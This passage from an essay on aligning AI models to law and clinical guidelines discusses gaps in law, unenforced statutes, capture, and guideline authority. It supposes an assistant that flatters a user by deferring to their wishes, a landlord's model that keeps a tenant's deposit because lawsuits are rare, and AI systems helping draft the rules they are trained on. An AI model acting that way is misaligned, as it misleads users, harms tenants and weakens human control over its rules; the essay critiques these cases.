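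Nay concedes that law leaves out many important values, and would let users choose an ethical framework to fill the gap. One of several options Boeglin considers is to look for the purpose behind a rule and apply that purpose more widely. Suppose the deposit statute covers homes but not storage units. A model could infer that keeping a customer's money without explanation is wrong in both cases. But lawmakers may have left out storage units deliberately, and the model would then be extending the rule against their wishes.

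Another of Boeglin's options is for the model to defer to the person it works for, as a human agent often does on matters outside the law. Boeglin thinks this makes gaps in the law much less of a problem, since AI systems will nearly always act for someone. But the model would then follow the user's preferences on everything the law does not cover, including whether to flatter the user. A law-abiding assistant would tell a user that a quarrel was entirely the other side's fault if the user wanted to hear that.

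Fiduciary duty might help here, because it requires an agent to serve the client's interests, which can differ from the client's wishes. A financial adviser who praised a client's terrible investment plan to keep the account would breach that duty. But courts developed the duty mainly for relationships where the interests at stake are fairly clear, such as money or property. They have decided far fewer cases about what loyalty requires of someone advising a friend on a family quarrel.

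### Laws that nobody enforces fully

Legislators usually write laws knowing that people will break some of them and that the police will catch only a few. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even when taking someone to hospital in an emergency. Perhaps neither the public nor the lawmakers wanted perfect obedience.

It is also hard to specify. Nay describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When run on the same real driving data, the programs differed significantly in the number and type of tickets they issued. One program might penalise a single second at one mile an hour over the limit, while another might allow a brief lapse.

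Boeglin argues that law should guide a model without dictating everything it does. The model would focus on laws that carry serious penalties and that authorities regularly enforce. For doubtful cases, he cites a procedure from the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe. If an action is clearly illegal, the model refuses. If it may be illegal, the model asks a human or AI legal adviser about the likely consequences and weighs them against the benefit to the user. Otherwise, it goes ahead.

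But courts may rarely enforce a law because the people it protects are poor. Suppose a landlord's software misses the deadline for a list of deductions, so the landlord owes the tenant the full $1,500 deposit. Only 5% of tenants sue, and a landlord who loses also pays $300 in costs. The expected cost of keeping the deposit is 5% of $1,800, or $90. A model that followed only regularly enforced laws would keep it.

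Whether a model should treat an unenforced law as optional depends on why the law goes unenforced. People tolerate speeding on the way to hospital because they think it is justified, while most tenants object to landlords keeping their deposits but lack the time or money to sue. A survey of tenants would be better than court records at showing why they don't sue, and tenants' ratings of the software's conduct might be too.

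### Who gets the laws they want

Nay accepts that interest groups influence legislation but maintains that legislation largely reflects what citizens believe. The evidence is mixed. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes in US policy. They found that the views of affluent people and business groups had a substantial independent effect on what the government did, while those of average citizens had almost none.

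Later researchers drew a milder conclusion from the same data. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) report in *When Do the Rich Win?* that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. So American policy may match what the middle class wants fairly often, though partly because the rich want the same thing. This is less reassuring for the poor, and not at all reassuring for people without a vote.

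Companies can also influence what the laws that regulate them mean in practice. Kolt and colleagues cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that American employers responded to discrimination law by writing anti-discrimination policies, and that judges came to accept the policies as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. AI adds a further risk, because if models help to draft statutes and judgments, and developers then train new models to follow them, AI systems will be helping to write their own rules. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking so that people keep the important decisions.

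Nay proposes that developers consider whether a law expresses the views of historically marginalised groups when they decide how much weight to give it. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that law spares developers from choosing values. Developers would still have to decide which groups count as marginalised and how much to discount a statute that ignored them.

The best reply to the charge of capture is that ratings are easier to capture than law. The company that profits from a model also hires its raters, writes their instructions and decides which of their ratings to use, so it can change the ratings by rewriting the instructions. A business that wants to change a statute has to persuade legislators, usually with opponents watching, and a later legislature can reverse the result. Law therefore has the better claim on this point, even in a country where the rich have too much influence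 over it.

### The authority of a guideline

This argument doesn't apply to clinical guidelines, because nobody elects the panels that write them. A guideline deserves a doctor's trust only so far as it is likely to be right, whereas the deposit statute binds a landlord even if its 30-day deadline is a bad idea, because the legislature had the right to set one. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test that suits guidelines. An authority is legitimate if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow it than when they decide for themselves. A good guideline would pass this test for most patients, since they cannot read hundreds of trials.

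This kind of authority is easier to lose. Once kidney specialists had shown what was wrong with the race correction, a doctor had good reason to stop using it without waiting for a new edition of the guideline. A judge who thinks a statute is mistaken normally has to apply it until the legislature acts. A model should therefore depart from a guideline more readily than from a law when strong new evidence appears.

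The evidence behind a clinical recommendation is often weak. Fanaroff and colleagues (2019) examined 2,930 recommendations in the current guidelines of the two main American heart associations. Only 8.5% had the support of several randomised trials or a single large one, and 41.5% rested on expert opinion alone. Following a recommendation based only on expert opinion means trusting a panel's judgment, so these recommendations are closer to expert ratings. They still have some advantages over ordinary ratings, because the panel discusses the question, publishes its reasons and admits that the evidence is weak.

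Even excellent evidence cannot settle how much a patient should mind each outcome. Devereaux and colleagues (2001) asked physicians and patients about a blood thinner that prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Patients would accept about 17 extra bleeds per 100 people treated in return for the strokes prevented, while physicians would accept only about 10. Neither group had the facts wrong, but the patients were more afraid of a stroke. A panel of physicians going by its own values might have advised against a drug that many patients wanted.

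Good guidelines allow for differences in what patients value. In 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that men aged 55 to 69 decide for themselves about prostate cancer screening after discussing it with a doctor, because the balance of benefit and harm depends on what each man values. A model that asked a man what worried him would follow this guideline more faithfully than one that just told him whether to get screened.

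Even when a guideline firmly recommends one treatment, the law usually lets a competent adult refuse it. A Jehovah's Witness may decline a blood transfusion that every relevant guideline supports, and the doctor must respect that decision even if the patient is likely to die. Kolt and colleagues list informed consent among the legal rules that a medical AI system should follow. A model that pressed every patient to accept the recommended treatment would therefore give guidelines more authority than the law gives them.
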